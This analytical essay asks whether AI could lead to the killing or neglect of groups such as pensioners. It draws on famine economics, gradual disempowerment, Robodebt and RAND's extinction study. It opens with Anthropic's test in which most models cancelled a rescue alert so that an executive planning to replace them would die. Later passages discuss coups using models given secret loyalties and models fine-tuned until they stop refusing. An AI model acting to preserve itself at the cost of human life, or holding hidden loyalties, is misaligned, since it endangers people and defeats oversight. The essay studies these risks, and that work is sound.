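Anthropic came closest to testing whether models would kill. In 2025 it put 16 leading models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional company, where an executive planned to replace the AI. The executive then became trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the AI could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. Anthropic described the situation as extremely contrived and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

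The models in this test took an action that they had reason to believe would kill someone, which counts strongly against the idea that present AIs would never do so. But they let the executive die because he was an obstacle to them, much as Omohundro's chess robot would resist anyone trying to switch it off. A pensioner with no power to replace them would have been in no danger. The tests of how models value lives showed uneven preferences but no plan to act on them, while Anthropic's test showed lethal action that did not depend on how much the victim's life was worth.

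## Can a group be eliminated without anyone deciding to kill?

In Anthropic's test, the models that cancelled the rescue had to act against a particular man, but a pensioner could die without anyone acting against her. She depends on a monthly payment and perhaps on a carer who comes every morning, and an office could stop either for reasons that have nothing to do with wanting her dead.

Deaths that follow when a group loses help are elimination by neglect only if more of its members die than would have otherwise, and if nobody stopped the help in order to kill them. Failing to replace income, care or protection that the group has lost also counts as neglect.

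### When withdrawing help is killing

One way to tell whether anyone wanted the deaths is to ask what those responsible would have done if the people had survived. Suppose a finance minister abolishes a heating allowance, and every pensioner survives the winter by moving in with relatives. The minister has still saved the money and has no reason to try anything else. But the German doctors who starved their patients on thin soup after 1941 were killing them, because they would have had to find another method if the patients had survived. Many of them also used lethal injections.

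Courts take a similar view. In 1918 an English appeal court upheld the murder convictions of a father and his partner who had deliberately let his seven-year-old daughter starve. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court counts depriving people of food and medicine as extermination when it is "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". An AI ordered only to cut pension spending would also fail the test, because every surviving pensioner adds to the spending it is trying to reduce, even though the ministry that gave the order wanted nobody dead.

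Deaths that somebody foresees but doesn't want are harder to classify. Suppose advisers tell the minister that her cut will kill about 300 people, and she goes ahead, hoping they are wrong. Governments often accept some deaths, for instance when they set a speed limit at 100 kilometres an hour instead of 80. But the more certain the deaths are, the less it matters that she didn't want them. English law lets a jury find that someone intended a death if he knew it was virtually certain to follow from what he did. By that standard, a minister who knowingly left a million people with no food at all could be found to have intended their deaths, even if her only aim was to balance the budget.

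Deaths like the 300 still count as neglect because nobody intends them, but they are not accidents. If the minister keeps the cut after coroners start reporting such deaths, she has decided to accept the ones that follow.

It also matters whose money it was. If a pensioner paid contributions for 40 years, stopping the pension is more like taking the coins from a beggar's bowl than no longer giving him any.

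### How people starve when there is enough food

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen explained how a famine can happen without a shortage of food. He used the word "entitlements" for everything people can legally obtain with what they have, including the food they grow, the food they can buy with their wages or savings, and whatever the state owes them. People starve when their entitlements don't include enough food, which can happen because a harvest fails or because wages fall.

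Someone who buys all her food can eat enough as long as

w + r + t ≥ p × m

Here w is what she earns in a day, r is her income from things she owns, t is what the state or her family gives her, p is the price of a kilogram of food, and m is the number of kilograms she needs.

Suppose a district grows 1,000 kilograms of rice a day for 1,000 people, who each need half a kilogram. Merchants sell the remaining 500 kilograms in a distant city for 10 rupees a kilogram, so rice costs the same in the district. Half of the people are labourers who own nothing and earn 10 rupees a day. Then the landowners buy machines, and the wage falls to 2 rupees.

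| | Wage | Transfer | Price per kilogram | Rice a labourer can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 kg |
| After the machines | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 kg |
| With a transfer | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.5 kg |
| Same transfer, dearer rice | 2 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 kg |

The harvest is the same as before, but the 500 labourers need 250 kilograms a day and can now afford only 100. The merchants have no reason to lower the price, because the city will pay 10 rupees for the rest. The labourers starve even though the warehouses are full and nobody has broken the law.

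Giving each labourer 3 rupees a day prevents this. It costs 1,500 rupees a day in a district whose rice is worth 10,000. But if richer buyers push the price up to 20 rupees, the same transfer buys only half of what a labourer needs, so the transfer has to rise with the price of food.

Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. By his figures, the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and rural labourers' wages hadn't kept up. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen's figures suggest. There is better evidence that transfers work from the Indian state of Maharashtra. When drought ruined harvests there in the early 1970s, the government hired millions of people for public works, and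 they bought food with their wages. There was much less food than usual, but no famine on the scale of Bengal's.

### When labour loses its price

If advanced AI made a person's work worthless, her wages would fall to almost nothing, and she would depend on property income and transfers. *Life after work* and similar forecasts predict that both will be generous. But people who own little would get very little income from property.

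*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which households differ in skill and wealth. In the version where automation mainly raises productivity, total consumption rises, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without automation. They have almost no income from assets, and their wages are exposed to competition from machines. This resembles Sen's account of famine, except that here the economy is growing. The model predicts only that these households become poorer, not that they starve.

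How far wages fall depends on how much productivity grows as the human part of the work shrinks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that as machines take over the last tasks and their work comes to dominate the labour supply, income from human labour becomes proportional to the human part of the work multiplied by a term for the productivity of the rest of the economy. If the human part shrinks to a hundredth of its size while the productivity term grows a hundredfold, people earn as much as before, but if the term grows only tenfold, they earn a tenth as much.

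*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys what governments could use instead of wages to distribute income. Retired people already live without wages, and in rich countries very few of them starve. So losing the ability to earn doesn't kill people by itself, but it makes their survival depend on whether others keep paying them.

### How institutions could stop serving people

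*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains a well-known argument for expecting the payments to stop. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, and that two things keep them that way. People act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and these institutions can't work without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second may matter more, and that this is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

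A person can buy a cup of coffee because she earns money and because thousands of farmers, shippers and baristas gain from supplying it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI did the work, most of that income would stop reaching workers. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would lose business to rivals using AI, which needs no sleep, minimum wage or social security contributions. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make them easier to replace.

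The result could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well and may even get richer, but they control a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs. They might be outbid for land and energy, as Barnett also warns, and companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans use because machines were more profitable customers. Virtual entertainment might be almost free while food was unaffordable.

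States would also come to need people less. Governments funded by AI profits could neglect their citizens' schooling and health, as the intelligence curse predicts. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments have always needed human police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders and have families among the people they are ordered to control. Machines would have no families. Laws that AI drafted and interpreted might also become so complicated that a person couldn't claim a benefit or appeal a decision without help from another AI.

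Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could write, spread and refine ideas among themselves, a belief could thrive however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss contempt for pensioners, but it would fit their account. The belief that unproductive people have no claim on others could become more popular even as more and more people became unproductive.

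Each of these changes could speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising to win looser rules and friendlier public opinion, and then automate more. Trying to stop the process in one place can make people more vulnerable in another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, that solves the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the government through taxes now depend on it for income. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't think redistribution is enough, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

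They consider extinction plausible but do not estimate its probability. They quote Andrew Critch, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicides, who guessed in 2024 that there was a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control in a way that led to its extinction. He thought the last people would most likely die in the 2040s. He did not derive these estimates from a model.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

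*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any say in where civilisation was going. This is the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. For mass death to follow, somebody must also take away the things people need to survive or outbid them for those things, and the argument is much vaguer about how that would happen.

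Another objection is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted in 2025, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half and give the money to people. If developers had learnt to make AI do what people intend, the heads of states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. The notes conclude that power would end up with a few people. Their guess is that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

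Defenders of the paper replied in the discussion below the notes that legal ownership isn't the same as control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that monarchy is a poor example of losing power gradually and unnoticed, because Charles I was beheaded and later monarchs gave way partly to avoid the same fate.

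The objection about ownership is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it does little to reassure a pensioner who owns no shares. If a few people controlled nearly all income, she would depend on them for food. One of the paper's defenders pointed out that a worker who loses his savings can go on working, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. One remedy suggested in the notes is to give everyone a stake in the stock market and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, and the government wouldn't have to decide every year whether to support them. But they would still depend on the state to protect their shares from theft and not to take the shares itself.

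Work from 2026 has focused on politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax AI and direct the money to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues had already objected that this relies entirely on the state just when the state has less reason to listen to its citizens. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions their assumption that present institutions serve people well enough for mistakes to be corrected. If that is too optimistic, the later steps of their framework need re-examining.

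Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic objection that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but no corrective feedback, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, perhaps well before AI was capable enough to replace them. The public alarm of September 2026 supports this view. But he expects major social conflict rather than a safe outcome, and conflict can also kill people. Resistance is also most useful early, while strikes still cost somebody money and police officers can still refuse to break them up.

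Pensions are evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Governments have paid old people for generations without needing their labour, which suggests that votes, affection and the expectation of growing old are strong reasons to support people. But today's pensioners live in states that need their children, so we can't infer from their treatment how a state would treat old people if it needed nobody.

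### nH Predict and UnitedHealth's patients

Institutions have already used computers to cut off money and care that people depended on. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports a lawsuit's account of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went into a nursing facility. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered less than three weeks of rehabilitation and then declared him fit to go home, although his therapist's notes described weak and paralysed muscles. His family paid about $150,000 to keep him in the facility until he died about a year later. Another patient, Dale Tetzloff, won an extension from 20 days to 40 after a stroke, though his doctor had recommended 100.

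In the lawsuit, the families blame nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment and disciplined employees who departed from them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT had earlier reported that internal documents set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length.

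UnitedHealth denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum says that the tool helps plan care but makes no coverage decisions, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

The 90% error rate that headlines often give for the program comes from the complaint, which also says that only 0.2% of patients appeal. If the insurer refused 10,000 patients, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win, but we couldn't be certain from those appeals how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower, though it could still be high. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* cites a federal investigation of nursing-facility requests, which found that insurers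 reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

No court has yet ruled on whether the program denied anyone care. A judge let some of the families' claims proceed in February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken*), and in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth may add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The insurer Humana faces a similar lawsuit over the same program, in which a judge dismissed some claims and allowed others (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

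Even if everything the families say about Lokken is true, he lost money but still received care, because his family could pay for it. A patient whose family could not pay would be in greater danger.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

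Suppose a student earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she received benefits and correctly reported no income. The scheme would average her income over the year and count her as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight for which she had reported none. She would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

Australia's Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and said these were unlikely to be the only such deaths, but nobody has established how many there were.

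Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful unless the law changed, so officials had reason to foresee that the debts would be invalid, though perhaps not that people would die. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based only on averages was unlawful, and it later repaid the money and compensated victims. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million dollars, subject to the court's approval. By then Australia's anti-corruption commission was investigating six people over their part in the scheme.

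### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a program trained on past cases to choose which claims officials should check, and one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Many of the victims had low incomes or a migrant background.

Most of the damage came next, when officials demanded repayment. If a parent had received 10,000 euros and failed to pay 500 of her own share of the childcare costs, they could demand the whole 10,000. Courts accepted this until 2019. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes or their marriages. Statistics Netherlands found that about 2,000 children of victims had been in care, but comparison with similar families did not show that the scandal had made this more likely.

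A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. The data protection authority fined the tax office 2.75 million euros for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Prosecutors decided not to bring a criminal case. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least 30,000 euros, but has taken years to assess what it owes many of them.

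### Would a more capable system do more harm?

None of these systems was an advanced AI. Robodebt's core calculation divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. The Dutch program chose which families officials would investigate, but people wrote the rule that ruined them. These cases show that institutions can harm a large group without intending to, even without advanced technology. The evidence that they caused deaths is much weaker than the evidence that they caused debts, and none came close to eliminating a group.

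The victims were mostly people who depended on payments from the state or an insurer, including sick old people and people out of work. No official or program had ranked them by worth, although they were roughly the people who would supposedly go first in a cull. They were vulnerable because a single office could stop their money. A surgeon with a salary and savings had little to fear from that office.

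Automation increased the scale of the harm. Before Robodebt, Australian staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, and the scheme could start that many in a week. The increase came from speed, low cost and the removal of staff checks on each case, not from the system's intelligence. A more capable system might have detected that averaging made no sense for a student with a summer job. It might also have produced more convincing reasons to refuse her, or predicted which claimants were least likely to appeal. Nobody has published the comparison needed to tell which effect is larger, which would run the same policy with a simple program and with a capable one and measure what happened to claimants, for any of these schemes.

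## Could it be carried out, and what would prevent it?

An office can ruin people just by stopping their payments, but killing a large group would require weapons, people or machines to use them, and a way to keep everyone else from interfering. Most published work on whether an AI could do this is about killing everyone, which is the hardest version of the task.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

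In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to describe how an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis, which was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

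Researchers looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate overheating of the planet as possible threats from AI. They concluded that some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times, their report also found that strict safeguards "at present" prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch, though this could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision.

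A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer still considers disease a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's more cautious conclusion that the researchers couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction and couldn't rule it out.

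Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat, which may disprove the hypothesis, although it is unclear, according to the report, how AI would help bring it about.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and the ability to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. The last would be very hard to achieve today, because data centres would lose power soon after the people who run the grid died. Even so, Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

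The report says that extinction wouldn't be plausible unless somebody intended it. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect people to die as a side effect of an AI pursuing its goals, but all three of RAND's scenarios are attacks. The researchers did not examine a machine economy that slowly took over the land and sunlight people need, so their study is weak evidence against that danger.

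Living in scattered populations does make humanity harder to wipe out, but it protects the species much more than it protects any one person. Suppose 1,000 isolated communities each have a 1% chance of surviving an attack. If those chances are independent, the probability that all of them die is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The species would almost certainly survive, even though the people in any given community would almost certainly die.

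### Permits, lawsuits and bank accounts

In a September 2026 CNA commentary, Toby Walsh objects that intelligence is not power, because of what he calls friction. Even if an AI got planning permission for its paperclip factories, he argues, there would be a public outcry and interest groups would go to court. He compares the factories to data centres, which people increasingly oppose.

The experience with data centres only partly supports his argument. Local opposition has stopped some, but companies have built many others with the help of lawyers, money and promises of tax revenue. An AI or its owner could use the same methods.

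The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND, that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or one for every 8,000 people in the country. That figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the previous days of fighting, but the invaders still took control by killing a tiny fraction of the population. On this view, an AI that had taken control could then take as long as it liked to kill the rest.

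The group adds that an AI might not need to use force. It could spread persuasive stories through the media until few people wanted to resist, or steal money and hire people to do what it couldn't do itself. Walsh could fairly answer that persuasion and money face obstacles too, since banks freeze accounts, police investigate and rivals argue back. The group admits that its scenario is speculative.

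Practical obstacles would do least to stop an AI that worked for an institution already in power. If a minister signed an AI's draft orders without reading them closely, the police and the planning office would carry out the AI's plans for as long as it kept the minister's trust.

Friction also hinders whoever has to act. A company that wants to build a factory has to get a permit, but when an office stops a pension, the pensioner has to find the documents and a lawyer. Slow courts would delay her appeal as well as the factory.

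### Why one group is easier to kill than everyone

After the Dutch surrender, the German occupiers murdered about 102,000 of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews. Dutch officials kept thorough population registers, which helped the occupiers find their victims. The occupiers didn't have to fight the rest of the population again, and most of those people kept working and were not in danger of deportation.

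RAND's four requirements are much easier to meet when the aim is to kill a single group. RAND didn't study that case, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

| What the killer needs | To kill everyone | To kill one group |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | To leave no survivors | To be rid of certain people |
| Control of physical systems | Weapons or factories that can affect the whole planet | The police, prisons or food supply of one country |
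| Helpers and secrecy | Helpers who would be bringing about their own deaths | Helpers who expect to live and perhaps to profit |
| Survival without people | Essential | Unnecessary, because most people stay alive and keep working |

People have met these requirements many times without AI. In 1994 Rwanda's government and its supporters killed at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's article argued that once someone controls a population, killing it is easy even with simple technology.

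A person may reasonably doubt that AI could wipe out humanity and still fear that someone will use it to kill people like them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry about people weaponising AI as well as about losing control of it. The Los Angeles Times adds that many researchers see the danger as people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. That description fits an ethnic minority or a rebellious province better than it fits retired workers.

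The history also limits how much of the risk can be blamed on AI. AI would make such a killing more likely only if it removed something that now stops governments from trying. The most obvious such obstacle is their need for people to carry it out.

### When people refuse

The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide. Each of them could have refused, and some Rwandans hid their neighbours instead. Refusal restrains a regime more when the regime needs many people and can't easily replace those who refuse.

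In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of almost 500 mostly middle-aged men, had orders to shoot Jews in the Polish town of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot eventually avoided it. The others killed about 1,500 people that day.

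Refusal has worked better against coups, which a few people at a critical point can stop. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal can also fail. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government arrested him and sent the troops without him.

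Seeing others refuse an order can make it easier to refuse. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another man what they believed were electric shocks. In a standard version of the experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers went to the highest voltage. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far.

Machines could remove this restraint at every stage, from filling in forms to firing weapons. During Aktion T4, the organisers suspected some asylums of protecting patients by listing them as good workers on the forms. A program that filled in the forms from medical records wouldn't protect patients this way unless someone had built it to.

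Suppose an order to kill has to pass through five officials, each with a 20% chance of blocking it. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 33% of the time. If software that always complies replaces four of them, that figure rises to 80%. Real regimes choose officials who are unlikely to object, so the true difference might be smaller.

Automation could also make killing less likely. Many killers in Rwanda and elsewhere acted from hatred, greed or fear of what their neighbours would do if they held back, and a machine need not have any of these motives. A machine reliably trained to refuse unlawful orders might have behaved better at Józefów than most of the policemen did, but the danger comes from machines that obey whoever is in charge.

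### Coups with machine soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country without the consent of its soldiers, civil servants and workers.

The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. The models would keep that loyalty after armies and ministries bought them, and might pass it on to models they helped build. Or the leaders of an AI project could keep its most powerful capabilities to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than their opponents.

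A coup might need only a small number of loyal robots if everyone else hesitated. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. Relying on such hesitation would make the plan a gamble, however. Today's armies still consist mostly of people, so this danger is further off than the misuse of AI by a government already in office.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models not to help with coups and let outsiders test them for secret loyalties. They also want governments to make sure no single person directs enough military AI to seize power. These rules are sensible, but they would restrain some of the people who would have to adopt them.

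A coup need not lead to mass killing, and most new dictators don't kill a large part of the population. But in the economists' model of mass killing, whether rulers kill depends partly on how much they can get away with. A ruler who no longer depended on soldiers or voters could get away with more.

### Weapons that select by profile

Once someone has activated it, a lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself, whereas a remotely operated drone can leave every decision about whom to attack to a human operator. The autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with "predefined target characteristics", according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and the person who launched it may not know whom it will strike, when or where.

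A weapon aimed at tanks might select them by shape and heat signature. People worry that a weapon could also select human targets by a face on a list, skin colour or apparent age. In the fictional short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, swarms of tiny drones assassinate political opponents this way. In reality, activists cited in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by Mint, say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not on a wide scale.

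These weapons are less suited to the kind of cull people fear than they seem. A camera can't show that someone is unemployed or receives a disability pension, so a government that wanted to find such people would also need its own records. It wouldn't need drones to kill people who can't leave their beds, because they already depend on others for food and medicine. Weapons that select targets by profile would be more useful against people who can run, hide or fight, such as members of a rebellious minority.

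The United Nations has hosted talks on autonomous weapons for more than ten years. The latest conference, in Geneva, ended early on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments agreed instead that a group of experts would spend two years developing an international instrument and would recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

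Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal sessions.

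In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict. Such a ban would rule out selecting human victims by profile in war.

Some observers and former military officers think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, and most countries joined at least one of the two treaties. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither, and in 2025 five European countries decided to leave the landmine treaty. A similar treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable without binding the countries that make the most advanced ones.

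International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would cause disproportionate harm to civilians. But this law, like the weapons convention, governs armed conflict. A government that used these weapons against unarmed people at home in peacetime would be breaking human rights law. Even a strong treaty negotiated in Geneva might therefore not cover the kind of cull that people fear.

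### Law, votes and families

The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges its members to prevent and punish genocide, which it defines as killing and other acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. This definition doesn't cover the old, the disabled or the unemployed as groups. A government that systematically killed its pensioners would be committing a crime against humanity, which the International Criminal Court can prosecute. But the United States, Russia and China haven't joined the court. To prosecute killings inside a country that hasn't joined, the court would normally need a referral from the UN Security Council, where all three have a veto.

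Rwanda had been a member of the Genocide Convention for 19 years when the genocide began in 1994. The law restrains people mostly through fear of what will happen after they lose power. It would do little to restrain a ruler who expected machines to keep him in office for life, or an AI acting on its own, which no international court could try.

Voting protects old people more than it protects severely disabled people or the long-term unemployed. The Census Bureau found that 76% of US citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Almost every younger voter also expects to be old one day. Severely disabled people are far fewer, and some can't easily vote. Most voters don't expect to spend years out of work. A majority could therefore abandon disabled or unemployed people without losing an election. Voting also protects people only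 as long as the government holds free elections, and the Nazis had abolished those years before they began murdering patients.

Families can protect people whom the state has condemned. Most of the Jews who survived openly in Nazi Germany were married to non-Jews. In early 1943 hundreds of wives and other relatives gathered outside a building on Berlin's Rosenstraße where the police were holding about 2,000 Jewish men. The police released nearly all of the men. Historians disagree about whether the protest led to their release, because the police may not have planned to deport them. But the regime had put off deporting Jews in mixed marriages, partly because it feared unrest among their relatives.

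The organisers of Aktion T4 sent families letters with false causes of death because relatives can't object to a killing they don't know about. A care home resident with no visitors may have no one to ask how she died.

### Models that refuse and rivals that interfere

AI companies train AI models to refuse requests that could help someone kill, and they monitor how people use their models. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The company acknowledged that the same research could have helped with vaccines, so a system that refuses everything dangerous will also refuse some useful work.

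Refusals by a widely used model could be more dependable than refusals by soldiers, because every copy has the same training. But a government that retrained the model to obey would change every copy at once, whereas it would have to bribe, frighten or replace soldiers one by one. Anyone with a downloadable model can also train it further until it stops refusing.

Even a model that still refused to help with killing might help without realising it, because each request could look like ordinary office work. One official could ask it to list the patients with the highest care costs, and another could ask it to draft a letter ending those patients' home visits. In Anthropic's test with the trapped executive, most of the models were willing to cancel the alert even though the danger was obvious.

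If several AI systems had similar abilities and answered to different people, no single one could easily take control. A newspaper's AI might detect that deaths in care homes had doubled, and a court's AI might find that the official explanation was false. This safeguard would work only if the systems stayed independent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be working separately. Systems from the same supplier might also share the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

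Competition between countries would protect people less from their own government than from a foreign one. A rival country's AI might deter an invasion, but few states have gone to war to save another country's citizens from their rulers. Pensioners, for example, would be safer if their own country's courts, newspapers and opposition parties had AI as capable as the government's.
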